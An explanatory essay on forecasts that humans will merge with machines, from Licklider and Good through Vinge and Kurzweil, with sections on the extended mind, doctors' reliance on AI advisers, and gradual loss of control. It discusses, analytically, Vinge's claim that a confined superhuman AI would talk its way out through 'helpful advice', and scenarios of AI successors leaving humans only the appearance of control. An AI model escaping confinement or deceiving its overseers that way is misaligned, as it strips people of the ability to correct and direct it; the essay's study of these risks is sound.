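# Predictions that humans will merge with machines, and the risk of a gradual, irreversible loss of control

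## What it means for humans and machines to merge

Since 1960, engineers, novelists and company founders have predicted that people and computers will think together as a single system. They agree on little about how this would happen.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor best known for the idea, expects a physical merger. In a 2006 article in the magazine The Futurist, published with Patrick Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, he wrote that billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, would enter the brain, work alongside its neurons and connect them to AI programs. Later, people would leave their biological bodies for a "software-based existence". In an interview that Engadget ran in *Hitting the Books*, he said the most important use of such robots would be to link the top layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to a synthetic neocortex in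 the cloud. He expects this by 2045, and told the radio programme Science Friday that people would then be able to shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined merging much more loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that it had already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds shape how they feel and search engines shape what they think. It could later involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become "really close friends with a chatbot". He expected the merge to be gradual, and added that gradual processes are hard to notice.

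Most smartphone owners have started to merge with machines by Altman's description, but nobody has merged yet by Kurzweil's. Both descriptions fit a broad definition of merger as any arrangement in which human and machine intelligence work as one system. At least three quite different arrangements meet this definition.

### Three forms of merger

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. It connects the brain to a computer and leaves the brain in place. Today's experimental implants let a small number of paralysed people move a cursor or produce words. As long as the device only reads, the wearer makes the decisions. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagined a person with an implant that rotates shapes faster than the mind's eye can, who must still choose whether to use it. The wearer's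 control is less clear when a device writes to the brain. Kurzweil's nanobots would suppress the firing of some neurons and create new connections between others, which could alter how the wearer chooses.

The brain itself could also be replaced or copied. Brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain, and it is called "uploading" when the aim is to transfer the person into the model. Nobody has emulated a human brain; the nearest work maps the wiring of very small brains, such as a fruit fly's. The model would make the decisions, within limits that the computer's owner could set. Whether it would be the same person is a separate dispute. In the article in Tucker's feature, Kurzweil extended this form of merger by arguing that even free-standing AI should count as human, because human-machine civilisation produced it and a copy of a working human brain would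 supply part of its design. That reading makes the forecast much easier to fulfil and much less interesting, because a merger could happen without any living person taking part.

In the third form, people rely on AI outside the body, connected to it by language, screens and habit. This form already exists on a large scale. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Such reliance belongs to an older tradition of intelligence amplification, which tries to make people more intelligent with tools or interfaces instead of building a separate AI. The user formally decides, since anyone can ignore a chatbot's answer, but the value of that power depends on how often people exercise it.

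### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

The best-known argument for putting a chatbot in the same category as a brain implant comes from Clark and Chalmers. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players can rotate a shape in their heads, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select it. They often press the button to find out whether the shape fits at all, so pressing it is part of how they work out the answer. If an implant did the same rotation inside the head, most people would call it thinking. The only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull, and using that difference to rule out the button press assumes that thinking happens only inside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

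The more famous example concerns memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, since the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. Suppose Otto had a twin with an identical brain and body who had written down 51st Street by mistake. The twin would walk to 51st Street, and the best explanation is that the different notebook entry gives him a different belief.

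They did not think that every handy object qualifies. Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

- the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it where it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he reads there;
- he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They considered the last of these arguable. They also expected the Internet to fail on several counts, except for people who were both unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting.

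Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that the argument commits what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Likewise, a mathematician's use of a pencil does not make the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4. On their view, whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that cognition needs states with meaning of their own, whereas the marks in a notebook mean something only by social convention. They accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the body, as Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, but they deny that any actually does.

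The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from close contact alone. Clark and Chalmers argue from the role the notebook plays, so the objection does not obviously apply to their argument. Adams and Aizawa also concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher reject the charge of fallacy but require the system as a whole to take responsibility for what it asserts. Otto and his notebook easily meet this requirement, but it is much less clear that a person who passes on a chatbot's answer does.

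A phone's address book passes the test about as well as Otto's notebook, provided the owner typed in the entries and never thinks to doubt them. A chatbot does worse because its answers are new text that the user has never endorsed, and they are wrong often enough that nobody should endorse them automatically. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is "consulted, not extended". Clark himself is more welcoming, and writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature.

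Reliance on outside AI can count as merger whichever side is right about Otto. A nerve and a muscle move an arm as one system, although neither is part of the other, and a person and a chatbot can work as one system in the same sense. But this does not show that the person's mind has grown to include the chatbot. Anyone who argues that people will be safe because the AI will be part of them needs that stronger claim.

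The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he automatically endorses what it contains. This does him little harm because he wrote the entries himself. When something else writes them, automatic endorsement means that he has stopped checking. The more automatically a user endorses what a chatbot writes, the less the user is deciding.

### The doctor and her adviser

In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist uses an AI adviser, which classifies a dark spot on a patient's back as harmless. The patient has told her that the spot has bled twice since the spring, but nobody entered this in his record. She orders a biopsy, which shows melanoma. In a second version, the clinic is running late, and she approves the AI's answer, which comes with two references, as she has approved every answer that month. In both versions, the file shows that a physician made the decision with AI assistance.

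Let *h* be the judgement the doctor would reach alone, *a* the adviser's answer, and *f*(*h*, *a*) what the clinic then does. She steers if changing *h*, with *a* unchanged, would at least sometimes change the result. If *f*(*h*, *a*) = *a* whatever she thinks, the joint system still includes her, but she no longer steers. Frequent agreement doesn't show whether she steers, because a careful doctor with a good adviser will agree with it on most days. The difference shows when the adviser is wrong, so Margondai and colleagues recommend that organisations plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

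Real doctors fall between the two cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered test questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The test of steering is the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When no source seemed to support the AI's answer, doctors kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the questions were exam-style, but the results suggest that the same doctor can steer in one case and not in the next, depending on how well supported the AI's advice looks.

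Doctors do not always give way to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-supported assessments in pathology, they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That share is low partly because the total includes assessments in which the advice was right. The same calculation for the dermatologists gives about 3%.

The doctor's judgement does not always help. Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 trial in which physicians using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, though doctors with AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older and simpler systems, found that combining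 humans and AI helped when the human was better at the task and hurt when the AI was better. If this holds for current systems, a hospital that cares only about accuracy will have reason to rely less on the doctor's judgement as the AI improves.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish the ability to check an answer from the setting of goals. A doctor who no longer checks diagnoses could still decide with her patient that comfort matters more than a few extra months of treatment. She keeps control of the goals as long as her choices affect what happens.

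### From AGI to loss of control

The forecasts concern AI far more capable than a clinic's adviser. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes.

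The singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast to foresee or follow. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who commented on Kurzweil's article in Tucker's feature, described it as the point at which greater intelligences run so many essential processes that "mere humans can't predict what happens next". A singularity in this sense and a merger in Altman's sense could each happen without the other.

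Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct or correct the systems that shape their future. Poor alignment is one route to it, but the doctor's case shows that there may be others. Even if her adviser were perfectly aligned, she could stop directing it precisely because it gave her no cause for complaint. One doctor who approves everything is not yet a loss of control, since the hospital can compare results, retrain her or switch the adviser off. It would become one if nobody at the hospital could do these things any longer. When the same process happens across a whole society, through many small handovers and without a takeover, researchers call it gradual disempowerment.

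One question is whether humans and machines will merge in the forms and by the dates forecasters have predicted. Another is whether people could turn back during a slow transition, or whether it would become irreversible, meaning that those affected have no realistic way to undo it. A slow transition helps only if people keep the skills they would need to go back, and the early evidence on that is thin. In a study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. Critics replied that the two groups of patients differed and that the study covered only nineteen doctors. Older research found, by contrast, that pupils who used pocket calculators became better at arithmetic.

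## From man-computer symbiosis to the first dated forecasts, 1960 to 1993

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, reported what he did during the hours he counted as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He had kept the record because he could not find a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose what to attempt based on how much clerical work it needed, not whether he was clever enough to do it.

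Licklider knew that one person was too small a sample, and hoped that he was not typical. Taken at face value, though, his figure limits how much faster clerical help could have made him. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the remaining 15% would have taken as long as before, so he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). To go faster, he would have needed a computer that also did some of the thinking.

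The computers of 1960 were of little use even for the preparation, because people had to work out a problem completely before handing it over. In Licklider's example, a commander directing a battle formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and waits until next week for 47 seconds of calculation, by which time the battle is over. Licklider wanted person and machine to work together while the problem was still taking shape. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program covered. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and plot the graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but he expected its role there to stay clearly secondary. This part of his division has not lasted, since AI advisers now do such work for dermatologists. He also left open whether people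 would always set the goals, giving them that role "at least in the early years".

Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology, and mutual dependence was part of the idea from the start. His example was the fig tree, which needs a certain insect to pollinate it, while the insect's larvae need the tree's ovaries for food. He contrasted symbiosis with the large automated systems of his day, whose human operators mostly did the jobs engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". A clinic where doctors approve whatever the adviser proposes looks more like one of those systems than like symbiosis.

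Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, which would end the partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. He reasoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range too wide to be much of a forecast.

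### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave a reason why the interim might end abruptly. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would start an "explosion", and that this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The argument became famous in the form he gave it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965:

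1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

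The third step is plausible once someone has built the machine, because people designed it and a much better designer could presumably improve on their work. The fourth step, the explosion, takes a long series of improvements. That requires designers to get better faster than the design problems get harder, which the definition does not guarantee.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had been less certain. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did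 have one, he hoped that specially bred men and women of genius might find a way past it.

He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Nobody had built one by the end of the century.

Many people who quote the argument leave out the condition about docility, as James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. On Barrat's reading, Good did not think people would know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them how. This is close to circular, because people could rely on the explanation only if the machine were already trustworthy. An untrustworthy machine could give them instructions that did not work. In Good's 1959 version, the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving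 human beings", which makes alignment the designers' task before the explosion begins.

Good wanted the machine built despite the danger. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, a claim that Barrat connects with Good's worries about war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

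### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Good had guessed his dates, but Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, tried to calculate one from the price of computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec, who was working on computer vision in the early 1970s, concluded that they were far too slow.

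In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec based the calculation on the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because scientists knew that it detects edges and motion, roughly as computer vision programs did. A program would need about a billion (10⁹) operations per second to match it. He then multiplied by the ratio of neurons in the whole brain to neurons in the retina, roughly 10,000 by his estimate, and got 10¹³, or 10 trillion operations per second. This assumes that a neuron elsewhere in the brain does about as much computing as one in the retina. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) scaled the figure by size instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and the total rose tenfold.

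| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | When computers would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10 trillion | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

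The estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold in 24 years, but this affects the forecast date less than one would expect. In 1974 Moravec found that the price of a transistor had been falling by a factor of 100 every decade. At that rate, an estimate that is too low by a factor of *k* makes the forecast too early by 5 × log₁₀ *k* years, which is five years for a tenfold error and 15 for a thousandfold error. The 1998 revision did not move the date, because prices had begun to fall faster.

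The supercomputer Moravec had forecast arrived early. In 2004, as he noted, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The machine did not bring humanlike intelligence, but this was not quite a fair test, since robotics researchers could not use such machines. The robotic vehicles he described that year ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. Still, he had forecast a date for the hardware but not for the programs. The futurist Alexander Chislenko had remarked in 1998 that if people could model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would only give them a lot of very fast insects.

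*Mind Children* forecasts a merger of humans and machines, and also describes the transfer of a mind into a machine neuron by neuron. Moravec expected computers to develop from tools into partners, and the partnership to become a symbiosis in which nobody could see where the natural partner ended and the artificial one began. But he believed it would matter little in the long run whether people were an intimate part of the new intelligences, whereas Licklider had hoped for a long and productive interim of partnership.

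### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Good's explosion with Moravec's hardware trend and gave the result the name that lasted. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, and he wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence could arise:

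- engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Two of the four, the networks and the interfaces, are mergers in the broad sense. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the hardware trend. He remembered a complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw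 power, which gives almost the same range, 2002 to 2032.

In the essay's abstract, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in March 2023. The sudden runaway he described, in which the old rules cease to apply, has not happened as of October 2026. It could still happen before his window closes at the end of 2030, so nobody can yet call the forecast wrong. He also wrote that if the forecast failed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could no longer automate the design of ever more complex chips. Moravec's figures show the opposite for the 1990s, when the fall in prices accelerated.

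Vinge's forecast is harder to check for mergers than for machines because he gave no threshold at which a person with a computer would count as superhuman. He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts, one of his routes to superhuman intelligence was complete before the forecast period began.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

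Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

His own pessimism about control is a problem for this argument. He said that Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would have little reason to race, since the winner would not control the machine. Competition better explains the steps before the last one, because each of these benefits its owner, and nobody may know which step is the last. The argument also assumes that rivals cannot check on one another, so it is stronger against a ban by one country than against an agreement that all of them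 can verify.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results from outside. Vinge argued that confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous design.

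### Amplification, and the creatures it would amplify

Vinge thought people could still influence the starting conditions, and for this he turned to intelligence amplification. He considered it "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. Building on the brain ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then building machines that replicate all of it.

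His suggested projects were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and networks to be accessible from portable devices. He complained that decision-support systems were too much like oracles, and asked for ones in which the user also guided the program. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity first. For implants, he estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Adding connections with far more capacity to the brain's existing pathways looked so difficult that he proposed installing them in animal embryos, while the brain was still forming.

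The chess proposal assumes that a person working with a strong program will beat the program alone, and this assumption matters for the whole amplification route. In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, teaming up helped only where the human was better at the task than the AI. If that pattern holds, amplification may be the easier way to begin but may still lose its advantage once machines are good enough to work alone.

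Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, because people would take part in whatever came next. By the end of the essay he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Although the essay recommended the merger, Vinge also doubted whether human instincts were suited to it, because millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind that engineers built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

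Even in his best case, in which humans become their own successors, those who remain unaltered would lose control. The successors would treat them kindly, perhaps giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The unaltered humans would be safe and believe they were in charge.

### Objections on timing and on the elite

In 1998 several writers replied to Vinge. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. If the first redesign raised a machine's ability by 10 points and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Hanson noted that average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. He also noted that computers had in effect made engineers much "smarter", yet Moore's law, the regular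 doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design.

Hanson's examples are good evidence about amplification, which describes people with better tools. They are weaker evidence about machines like Good's that would do all the work themselves. In Hanson's examples, people still did the part of the work that computers could not do, like the 15% in Licklider's diary, and that part held back the rest.

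Max More, a philosopher who welcomed the prospect of superintelligence, thought it would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that superintelligent minds would still have to run experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower organisations, and that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He also thought large gains in intelligence could take years, decades or centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity quickly. He shared Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and had T-shirts with the words "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. Vinge discussed the speed of the transition again in a 2005 talk on soft and hard takeoff.

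The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg asked whether a new technology spreads before its first owners can use their lead to get further ahead, a question that bears on the sinister elite. Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one, and by the late 1990s a sizeable share of the population owned one. If implants or other aids to thinking spread as quickly, the elite might not last long. But a phone did not make its owner much better at inventing the next phone. Sandberg thought intelligence amplification would speed up both the growth of technology and its spread, and he did not claim to know whether people would end up more equal or less.

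## Kurzweil's dates for the merger and how they have held up, 1999 to 2026

Hanson and More expected machine intelligence to change the world gradually. Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, expected the change to be abrupt and set dates for it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the singularity for 2045 and defined it as a vast expansion of human intelligence through merger with machines. This definition requires a merger, so 2045 is his date for both. Vinge would have counted any superhuman machine, whether or not people had merged with it.

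### The law of accelerating returns

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil first studied the pace of technology because he had noticed that technology companies often build what they intended but finish after the opportunity has passed.

Kurzweil concluded that technology progresses exponentially, not linearly as most people expect, because each generation of tools helps people make the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. A single technology grows exponentially only for a while, and he compares it to the rabbits that multiplied in Australia until they ran out of food. He argues that in computing, another technology has taken over each time one reached its limit. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and in Edge's *The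 Singularity* he calls it just one method of bringing exponential growth to computers.

The end of Moore's law would therefore not refute him, as long as a sixth technology arrived in time. He expected it to be three-dimensional molecular circuits, and in 1999 he predicted chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019. A reader commented under *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2013 scoring of Kurzweil's forecasts, that in 2020 silicon still dominated and nanotube chips were "not even on the horizon".

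Kurzweil applies the law to technology as a whole. In the article in Tucker's feature, he wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He appears to count each decade at the speed it reaches by its end. The first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and counts as 20 years, the second counts as 40, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the rate, counts as 10,240:

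10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

A smooth curve gives about 14,800 years of progress. The difference matters little, because nobody can measure a "year of progress". The same method makes the twentieth century worth 20 years, the figure in Tucker's feature, but Kurzweil said 25 on Edge.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees Moore's-law curves everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. The Australian economist John Quiggin offered practical counterexamples in *Singularity draft review* (2005). The American publisher took six weeks to get Kurzweil's book to him, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, and the average American spent more time driving to shops and work than a generation earlier. Quiggin thought that only the appeal to Moore's law deserved to be taken seriously. The 2045 date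 depends on little else, since Kurzweil derived it from the price of computing.

### How the book arrives at 2045

Kurzweil starts with the computing power of one brain, which he estimates in three ways:

- Moravec's retina calculation, this time scaled by weight, gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- A program that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10¹¹. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of its neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole.
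- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed about 10⁸, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons that makes 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious, and treats the agreement among the three estimates as evidence that they are about right. But all three use the same method, scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. If engineers have imitated the simple parts first, all three estimates are too low.

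The rest is multiplication:

1. With 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each of 10¹⁰ people, humanity has 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000.
4. It will therefore add 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵ calculations per second each year.
5. That is 10⁹ times humanity's 10²⁶, so the machines built in a single year will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

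The argument depends mostly on the second step. The book gives several prices leading up to it, and they do not lie on one smooth curve. The doubling times below follow from those prices if "early 2030s" means 2032 and "mid-2040s" means 2045.

| Year | Calculations per second for about $1,000 | Implied doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10⁹ | |
| 2025 | 10¹⁶ | 10 months |
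| Early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 25 months |
| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 5 months |

Kurzweil adds that special-purpose chips and idle computers on the Internet could raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰. Reaching his 2045 figure from there would require a doubling every eight months, which is still faster than the yearly doubling he reports for his own time. Elsewhere in the chapter he predicts that a $1,000 computer will overtake all human brains by 2050. So even by his own figures, 2045 is a rounded date that could be off by some years.

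By 2019 computing power per dollar was already behind Kurzweil's earlier schedule. In 1999 he had predicted that a desktop computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, a shortfall of between one and two thousand times. At one doubling a year, that gap would take ten or eleven years to close. The iMac Pro was not the cheapest way to buy computing power, so the true gap was probably smaller. But the speed of single processors had stalled long before. A reader of Quiggin's review noted that Intel's chips reached about 3 gigahertz around 2002 and barely got faster in the following decade. Manufacturers instead put more processors on each chip, which helps only with work that a program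 can split into parallel parts.

### What happens if an estimate is wrong

Kurzweil argued that errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If it is too low by a factor of 1,000, he wrote, the singularity comes about eight years later, and if it is too low by a factor of a million, about 15 years later. The logic is sound, as it was for Moravec's estimates, because a factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings. The length of the delay depends on how quickly computing power per dollar doubles.

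| Growth in computing power per dollar | Delay from a thousandfold error | 2045 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's, with doublings that speed up | 8 years | 2053 |
| One doubling a year | 10 years | 2055 |
| A hundredfold every decade, Moravec's figure from 1974 | 15 years | 2060 |
| One doubling every two years, Quiggin's figure | 20 years | 2065 |

An error of this size is quite possible. Kurzweil himself thinks that copying a particular person, rather than matching what a brain can do, might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 1,000 times the figure behind the 2045 date, because the model would have to include the behaviour of single connections between neurons. By his rule, computers powerful enough for uploading would arrive about eight years after computers powerful enough to match a brain's abilities.

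The choice of threshold is a larger source of uncertainty. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers built each year will match the combined computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s. He places the singularity later, when they exceed it a billionfold, because he says the earlier expansion of intelligence is not profound enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, finds no clear reason why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. A factor of a billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should surely have happened. But a different threshold moves the date by more than a decade, which is more than Kurzweil allows for a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power.

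AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares all living brains with the computers built in one year, when he should compare them with all the computers in use. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. A more important problem is that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

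### Three forecasts that need different evidence

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029, that nanobots will link the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence enormously by 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps the 2029 and 2045 dates. His estimate of the gain in intelligence has varied more. The 2005 book gives a factor of trillions in one passage and a billion in the passage that sets the 2045 date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him on a billionfold gain through merging, while in other recent statements he has said a millionfold. These figures may not all measure the same thing. If they do, his own rule implies that each factor of 1,000 should move the date by several years, but the date has stayed at 2045.

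Cheaper hardware supports the 2029 forecast most directly. Kurzweil conceded in 2005 that enough computing power was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, and he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and that working models of brain regions were following close behind. Engineers instead built today's language models by training neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, on enormous quantities of text, and each increase in computing power let them train larger ones. One of Kurzweil's companies had used a small version of this method, training a program on thousands of hours of recorded speech. Copying what the program had learned to other computers then took only seconds. So the hardware trend helped AI more than it would have if progress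 had depended on brain scans. Computerwoche's summary of his timeline, *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, includes computers that simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has built one.

The price of computation is a poor guide to progress towards the nanobots, which need much more than computing power. In Tucker's feature, Kurzweil extrapolated from the shrinking size of components. He said that engineers were reducing them by a factor of more than four per decade in each dimension, or about 100 in volume, so most electronic and many mechanical devices would have parts smaller than 100 nanometres by the 2020s. Ordinary chips had already passed that mark when he wrote, but he admitted that they were still flat and could not assemble copies of themselves, which he considered an essential step. Quiggin objected that people had started to call standard electronics "nanotechnology"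 because its parts were small enough, while the atom-by-atom kind had yielded no visible products. Besides small parts, a nanobot in the brain would need power and a way to find the right neurons, and it would have to do no harm.

The 2045 forecast depends on the other two coming true, but the calculation behind it includes no measure of the connection between brain and machine. The total of 10³⁵ calculations per second would be the same if nobody had an implant. Kurzweil makes it a forecast about people by counting the machines as the "nonbiological portion of our intelligence", much as he counted free-standing AI as human in Tucker's feature. Readers who do not accept that definition need to know how many neurons a device can reach and how much information it can carry. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown far more slowly than computing power.

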